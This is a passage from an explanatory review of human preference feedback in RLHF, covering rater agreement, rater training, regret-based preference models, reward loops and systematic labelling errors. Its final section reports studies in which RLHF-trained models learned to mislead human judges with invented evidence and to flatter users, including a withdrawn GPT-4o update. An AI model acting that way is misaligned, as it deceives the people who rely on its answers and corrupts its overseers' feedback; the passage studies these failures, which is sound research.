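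People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people which of two answers they would rather receive, then asked ten of them again three days later. They chose the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. They did so 74 per cent of the time when they had first called that answer "much better", and 59 per cent when they had called it "slightly better". These percentages imply groups of 46 and 29 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance.

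| Data | Who agreed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two raters | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | A rater and a researcher, on one model's summaries | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers, on the same summaries | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two raters who had passed a screening test | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two raters who had not taken the test | 77.3% |
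| *TaP* | Two people | nearly 80% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | One person, three days apart | 68% |

The 77 per cent in the second row comes from the summaries that the researchers had labelled most. Across all the training data, raters and researchers agreed about 73 per cent of the time.

### Choosing and checking raters

Ziegler and colleagues (2019) left quality control largely to a labelling company, which mixed test questions into the real ones, estimated each worker's reliability and threw away work from the unreliable ones. Even so, raters picked the same text as the researchers only 44 per cent of the time for positive style and 38 per cent for Reddit summaries. Choosing at random among the four options would give 25 per cent.

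Stiennon and colleagues supervised their raters much more closely. During paid training, new raters sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the weakest performers. Between 10 and 20 per cent of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement. Raters could ask questions in a chat room or during office hours.

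The instructions listed criteria for a good summary in rough order of importance, starting with whether it captured the essence of the post. Before reading the post, raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed once they had read it.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors who did well on a screening test. The test measured sensitivity to different groups' preferences, ability to spot harmful text, and how often candidates agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers. Yet a group of raters who had not taken the test agreed with each other slightly more often than the contractors who had passed it. The instructions also changed during the project. Raters put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.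 Raters who followed the instructions correctly could therefore favour an answer in training and mark the same answer down in the evaluation.

Researchers have handled doubtful labels in different ways. *Omni-Reward* dropped 15 per cent of its samples because raters could not agree on a winner. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of 972 judgements for incomplete answers, failed attention checks and similar problems, and tested models only on the pairs rated "much better". By contrast, Stiennon and colleagues found that removing low-confidence labels made their reward model less accurate, and that leaving out the raters who agreed least did not help. This is probably because the first two papers used the labels for testing, which requires correct answers, whereas Stiennon and colleagues used them for training, where mistakes can average out.

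### What became of the earlier findings

Text systems kept using comparisons instead of scores. Ziegler and colleagues first tried ratings from 1 to 10, which can carry more information per label, but found it hard to tell how well a rater was doing. Christiano and colleagues had chosen comparisons for a different reason, that people compare more consistently than they score. Stiennon and colleagues also recorded how confident a rater was in each choice, on a nine-point scale, but their training formula used only which summary the rater preferred.

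Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10 per cent of answers were random, which limited the effect of any one label. The published formulas for the 2020 summarization project and InstructGPT contain no term for random answers, so a mistaken label that contradicts a confident prediction changes the reward model almost as much as any single label can. Both projects relied instead on training and supervising raters to prevent mistakes.

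People who trained Sophie and the TAMER agents praised more than they punished. Asking raters to compare two answers largely cancels this positive bias, because a generous rater is generous to both. If a rater adds 2 points to every score, 5 and 4 become 7 and 6, and the difference is still 1. A rater who favours long or flattering answers still distorts the result, because that preference can raise one answer's score more than the other's.

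**Rising standards.** In the virtual-dog experiment, people rewarded or punished the same step depending on how the dog had behaved before. A rater comparing two answers applies the same current standards to both, so a rater who has become stricter can still choose the same winner. The choice can still change if raters change what they value, for example by starting to care more about accuracy than brevity. Christiano and colleagues kept only the latest 3,000 labels on Atari, while Stiennon and colleagues trained each new reward model on every label they had collected. To detect drift, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between a basic model's summary and a human-written one in most batches and tracked how often raters preferred each. The rate stayed roughly constant.

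Raters may also still behave like teachers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement because they wanted it to learn certain norms. Sophie's players had likewise used rewards to communicate more than "good" or "bad".

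### Separate models for people who disagree

Cobot learned a separate policy for each user, whereas InstructGPT used a single reward model fitted to all the raters' rankings. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this aligns the model with a particular group, mostly their raters and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

They also tested how much individual taste mattered. They divided the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the choices made by raters they had learned from and 69.6 per cent of those made by the new group. Most of what the models learned therefore carried over to other raters. But all the raters had been hired through the same process, so this is weak evidence about a wider public.

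Pooling ratings works badly when groups of raters want opposite things. If 60 per cent of people prefer short answers and 40 per cent prefer long ones, a single reward model gives short answers higher scores, and training can then make nearly every answer short. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to pick up superficial features such as text format.

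Several methods have brought back something like Cobot's approach. In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues sort raters into groups, learn a reward model for each, and train the language model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. They report that win rates for minority groups rose by more than 33 per cent without a loss for the majority. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), Poddar, Wan and colleagues use one reward model for everyone but give it a short numerical description of each user, inferred from a few of that person's comparisons. This eases the problem that left most of Cobot's policies close to random, because what the model learns from one user helps it interpret the next user's comparisons.

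Training a personal model still requires separating taste from noise. If a person's labels disagree with the pooled model 30 per cent of the time, that person may have different preferences, or may be as inconsistent as the ten people who reversed about a third of their choices within three days. Asking people the same questions twice would help distinguish the two, but leaves fewer labels for new questions.

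### Preferences that follow regret

Even a perfectly consistent rater can mislead a reward model that misreads the answers. The model of Christiano and colleagues assumes that people prefer the clip with more total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people look at how good the decisions were. They measure this by *regret*, the amount that a clip's actions lose compared with the best possible policy. Where actions have predictable results,

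regret = V\*(start) − [reward during the clip + V\*(end)]

Here V\* is the value of a state if the agent acts perfectly from then on. The probability that a person prefers the first clip is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(regret₂ − regret₁)))

Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away, so V\*(start) is −5. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and the other shows two steps away from it:

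| Clip | Reward during the clip | V\*(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Away from the goal | −2 | −7 | 4 |

Both clips earn −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split in people's preferences. The regret model predicts a 98 per cent chance that they prefer the first. It also handles the comparison between a car that scrapes a wall while escaping a crash and one that is speeding towards a wall but has not hit it yet. The scraped car has less reward so far, but most people would probably say it was driven better.

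When outcomes depend on chance, the regret formula adds up V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over the steps, where Q\* is the value of taking an action and then acting perfectly. Buying a lottery ticket therefore counts as a bad choice even if the ticket wins. Each term is an advantage with its sign reversed, but it compares the action with the best policy, whereas COACH compares it with the agent's current policy. An action's regret in a given state therefore does not change as the agent improves, so regret cannot explain why people judged the virtual dog by its history.

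To test the idea on people, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Moving cost money, reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They measured how well each model predicted choices it had not seen:

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
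|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, but neither predicted them well. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that ended in a better position relative to its start, which summed reward cannot explain. With about 20 to 90 preference labels, the regret model also produced a nearly perfect policy more often, but with about 180 or more, both models always did.

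The comparison was reasonably fair to summed reward, since the researchers had collected some of the pairs to help it. But the evidence comes from one small game whose rules everyone had just learned, and a person who does not know the best way to do a task cannot judge how far a clip falls short of it.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that RLHF usually fits a number to each step so that the sums explain people's choices. If people choose by regret, those numbers approximate the advantage under the best policy. The agent then treats them as rewards and adds them up over time, although the rater has already taken the future into account.

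This does no harm when the numbers are exact. In the example above, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so an agent that adds up the advantages still walks to the goal, whatever its discount factor. It may learn faster, because each step's advantage already shows whether the step was right.

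As in the 2017 system, comparisons do not fix the zero point of the reward, so an agent can earn more by never reaching the goal. Suppose the model learns +3 for a step forward and +1 for a step back, instead of 0 and −2. Without discounting, walking to the goal earns 15 points in total, but stepping forward and back earns 4 points per round trip indefinitely. Knox and Stone had found this positive-circuits problem in 2012.

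Knox and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds with simulated preferences. They compared an agent that added up the learned numbers with one that took the action with the highest number, which is TAMER's rule. The two did equally well in 1,005 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of the other 75, they had correctly predicted which agent would do better from whether any loop had a positive total. Adding clips that continue past the end of the task, with zero reward after the end, brought the best action's number closer to 0 and reduced the risk.

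For a chatbot, this changes the interpretation of training more than the code. InstructGPT's training treats each reply as a complete task, so it ignores how the reply affects the rest of the conversation. If the score is a reward to be summed, this amounts to setting the discount factor between turns to 0 without giving a reason. If the score is an advantage, a discount factor of 0 makes sense, because raters have already considered where the conversation is heading. However, raters must then foresee the later turns, which is harder than seeing that a vehicle is moving away from its destination.

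### Replies to the regret model

The regret model assumes that raters can work out the best policy. *SP3O* (2026) objects that this requires them to understand everything that could happen in the environment, and proposes a model in which they need to understand only what follows from the policy they are judging.

Marklund and Van Roy's *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) replaces the true future with the one the person expects. A clip's score is its reward so far plus the reward the person thinks will follow. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same formula:

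score = reward during the clip + V(end)

In the example, this gives −5 and −9, a difference of 4, the same as with regret. The two models make different predictions if the rater is wrong about the world. Someone who believes there is a shortcut behind the agent might prefer the clip that moves away from the goal. Marklund and Van Roy show that an algorithm can still infer what a rater wants, whatever the rater believes.

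Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that true regret should also depend on the policy the agent is following. Suppose the agent takes one step towards the goal but will then waste four steps wandering. The step was perfect, so its advantage under the best policy is 0, but the agent's expected return is −9 instead of −5, which gives a regret of 4. Ignoring this difference can lead an algorithm to mistake the results of a bad policy for bad luck. Their method therefore records which policy produced each clip, and they report better results on simulated control tasks. However, this definition of regret doesn't match well how people gave feedback to the virtual dog. It would predict harsher feedback for a step by the dog with the worst record, but people were kinder to that dog.

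Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply this version to written reasoning. They argue that a person who reads half a solution imagines how it will continue, and so may prefer an unfinished argument on the right track to one that has produced more so far. They report consistent gains on mathematics benchmarks and human preference data. These gains do not show that people judge by regret, since a formula can improve training for other reasons.

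### Teaching raters to fit the formula

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's stated preferences fit the formula instead of looking for a different formula. They reused the delivery game with the same rewards, aiming to change how people expressed their preferences without changing what they wanted.

In one experiment, people saw each clip's total reward or its regret. Nobody told them to use the number, but their choices moved significantly towards it in both cases. Showing these numbers requires a known reward function, so the experiment shows only that people can be influenced. A more practical version taught people to calculate one of the two quantities before they labelled anything. With ten people in each group, both kinds of training worked in the same game. When people moved to a new game, training in total reward still had an effect but training in regret did not.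 Those trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating, and untrained people's choices were already fairly close to regret.

The simplest intervention changed only the question. Nine people were asked "Which path do you prefer?", nine were asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and nine were asked which path reflected better decision-making. The question about outcomes significantly shifted choices towards summed reward, but the question about decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random teleporting tunnels, a question designed to encourage a third formula significantly shifted choices towards regret instead.

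Training people to judge by summed reward made them follow that model more closely, but the reward functions learned from their choices led to worse policies than those learned from untrained people. The researchers attribute this to the fact that the model cannot recover some reward functions even from ideal data. The groups were also small. The wording result still matters for language-model data because instructions that look neutral may change what a preference means.

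### Errors that more labels cannot fix

Random errors tend to cancel out when several labels are combined. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 per cent, which is close to what independent errors would produce. If labellers and researchers are equally accurate and their errors are independent, 72 per cent agreement means that each label is right about 83 per cent of the time, and the majority of three would match a researcher about 78 per cent of the time. The team still collected only one label for most comparisons so that they could cover more summaries.

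A systematic error pushes many labels in the same direction. Suppose raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one 55 per cent of the time. Collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of that rate, and the reward model learns to score the wrong answer 0.2 points higher. Training then magnifies the difference. With the drift penalty set to 0.05, as for the 2020 summaries, the best policy multiplies the odds of the confident answer by exp(0.2 ÷ 0.05), or about 55. A model would go from giving such answers 10 per cent of the time to giving them 86 per cent of the time, if training reached that optimum.

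Raters who often agree can still be wrong, because people can share a bias. Language models may share more biases than people do. In *TaP*, models that labelled preferences agreed with each other more than 90 per cent of the time, well above the rate for people, but their agreement does not show whether their labels were right.

Raters for an early text system by Ziegler and colleagues liked summaries that copied sentences from the source, and the trained model learned mostly to copy. Stiennon and colleagues report that the raters thought its summaries were good but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. The models that Stiennon and colleagues trained learned to write longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the rate at which people preferred these summaries to human-written ones by about 5 percentage points, to about 65 per cent for the larger model. The preference for longer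 summaries is not purely a bias, since they can cover more of the post.

A surprising preference can mean that raters have noticed a fault in the reference data. For example, raters liked the first three sentences of a news article better than its published highlights. When the researchers examined 20 strong cases of this preference, they found that 13 of the highlights left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article.

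### Convincing answers and flattery

Language models can learn to give answers that only seem correct, much as the simulated hand only seemed to grasp a ball. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. Some answers contained invented or selectively chosen evidence, and some faulty programs passed the tests that people wrote for them. People with more time would probably have caught more errors, but raters who label thousands of answers also work under time pressure.

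*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that raters in existing preference data were also more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views. The five AI assistants it studied tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. The paper also tested a reward model used for Claude 2 on common misconceptions. The model scored a well-written answer that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95 per cent of the time. When the correction included a helpful explanation, it usually scored higher than the flattering answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

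In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because the model had become noticeably flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company's explanation, says that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Thumbs ratings are evaluative feedback, like the feedback Cobot received, and users give them without a second answer to compare. A user who is pleased to be agreed with can therefore reward the agreement without seeing a franker answer.

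Users may have little reason to correct a model's flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering answers higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again, so a reward model trained on their ratings would have learned to favour flattery.
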